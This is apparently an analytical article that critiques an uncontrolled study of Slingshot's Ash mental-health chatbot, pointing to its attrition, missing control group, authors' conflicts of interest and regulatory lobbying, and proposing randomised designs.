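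The researchers reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. They removed 563 as possibly fraudulent, partly with a trick question about petrol being the best medicine. Another 344 people declined to take part, 56 had technical problems and 540 did not meet the criteria. One criterion was completing at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the results exclude anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and never answered again. Only 160 of the 305 gave a score at ten weeks. If the other 145 had not changed, and both groups had started at the same level, the average fall would be 2.8 points instead of 5.3.

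Without random assignment, the study also can't show how much of the improvement came from Ash. It admitted only people with raised scores, who tend to improve anyway. In the Therabot trial, people on the waitlist improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks. If Ash's users would have improved as much without the app, Ash accounts for about one point of their 5.3-point improvement. The two studies enrolled different people, so this is only an illustration, but nothing in the Ash data rules it out.

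Hull and colleagues reply that their results exceed the usual improvement in control groups, and that fewer users got worse than the 12% typical of waitlists. On the PHQ-9, 5 of 218 had got worse after six weeks. But 87 people gave no score at that point, and if 30% of them had got worse, the overall rate would be about 10%. Users also met people from outside their household 2.17 times a week, up from 1.43 at the start. This is weak evidence against the fear that chatbots replace friends, because the study ran from spring into late summer, when people may go out more anyway.

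The study is more useful for questions that don't need a control group, such as how many people kept using the app without daily reminders (97% in the first two weeks and 43% in weeks seven to ten) and how often the crisis filter was triggered. The users were not quite typical, though, because the researchers excluded people with psychosis, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts.

Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, and a third holds shares in it. Hull spoke at the FDA committee's meeting, where he urged members to treat generative wellness products as low-risk and avoid overly prescriptive new rules. A study without a control group is weak support for that request, particularly when its users' average starting score was in the range for moderately severe depression.

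Slingshot could get much better evidence from the same app. It could ask a random half of new users to wait six weeks, with a crisis line available in the meantime. To test an update, it could give the new version to a random half of users a month before the rest and compare the two versions during that month.
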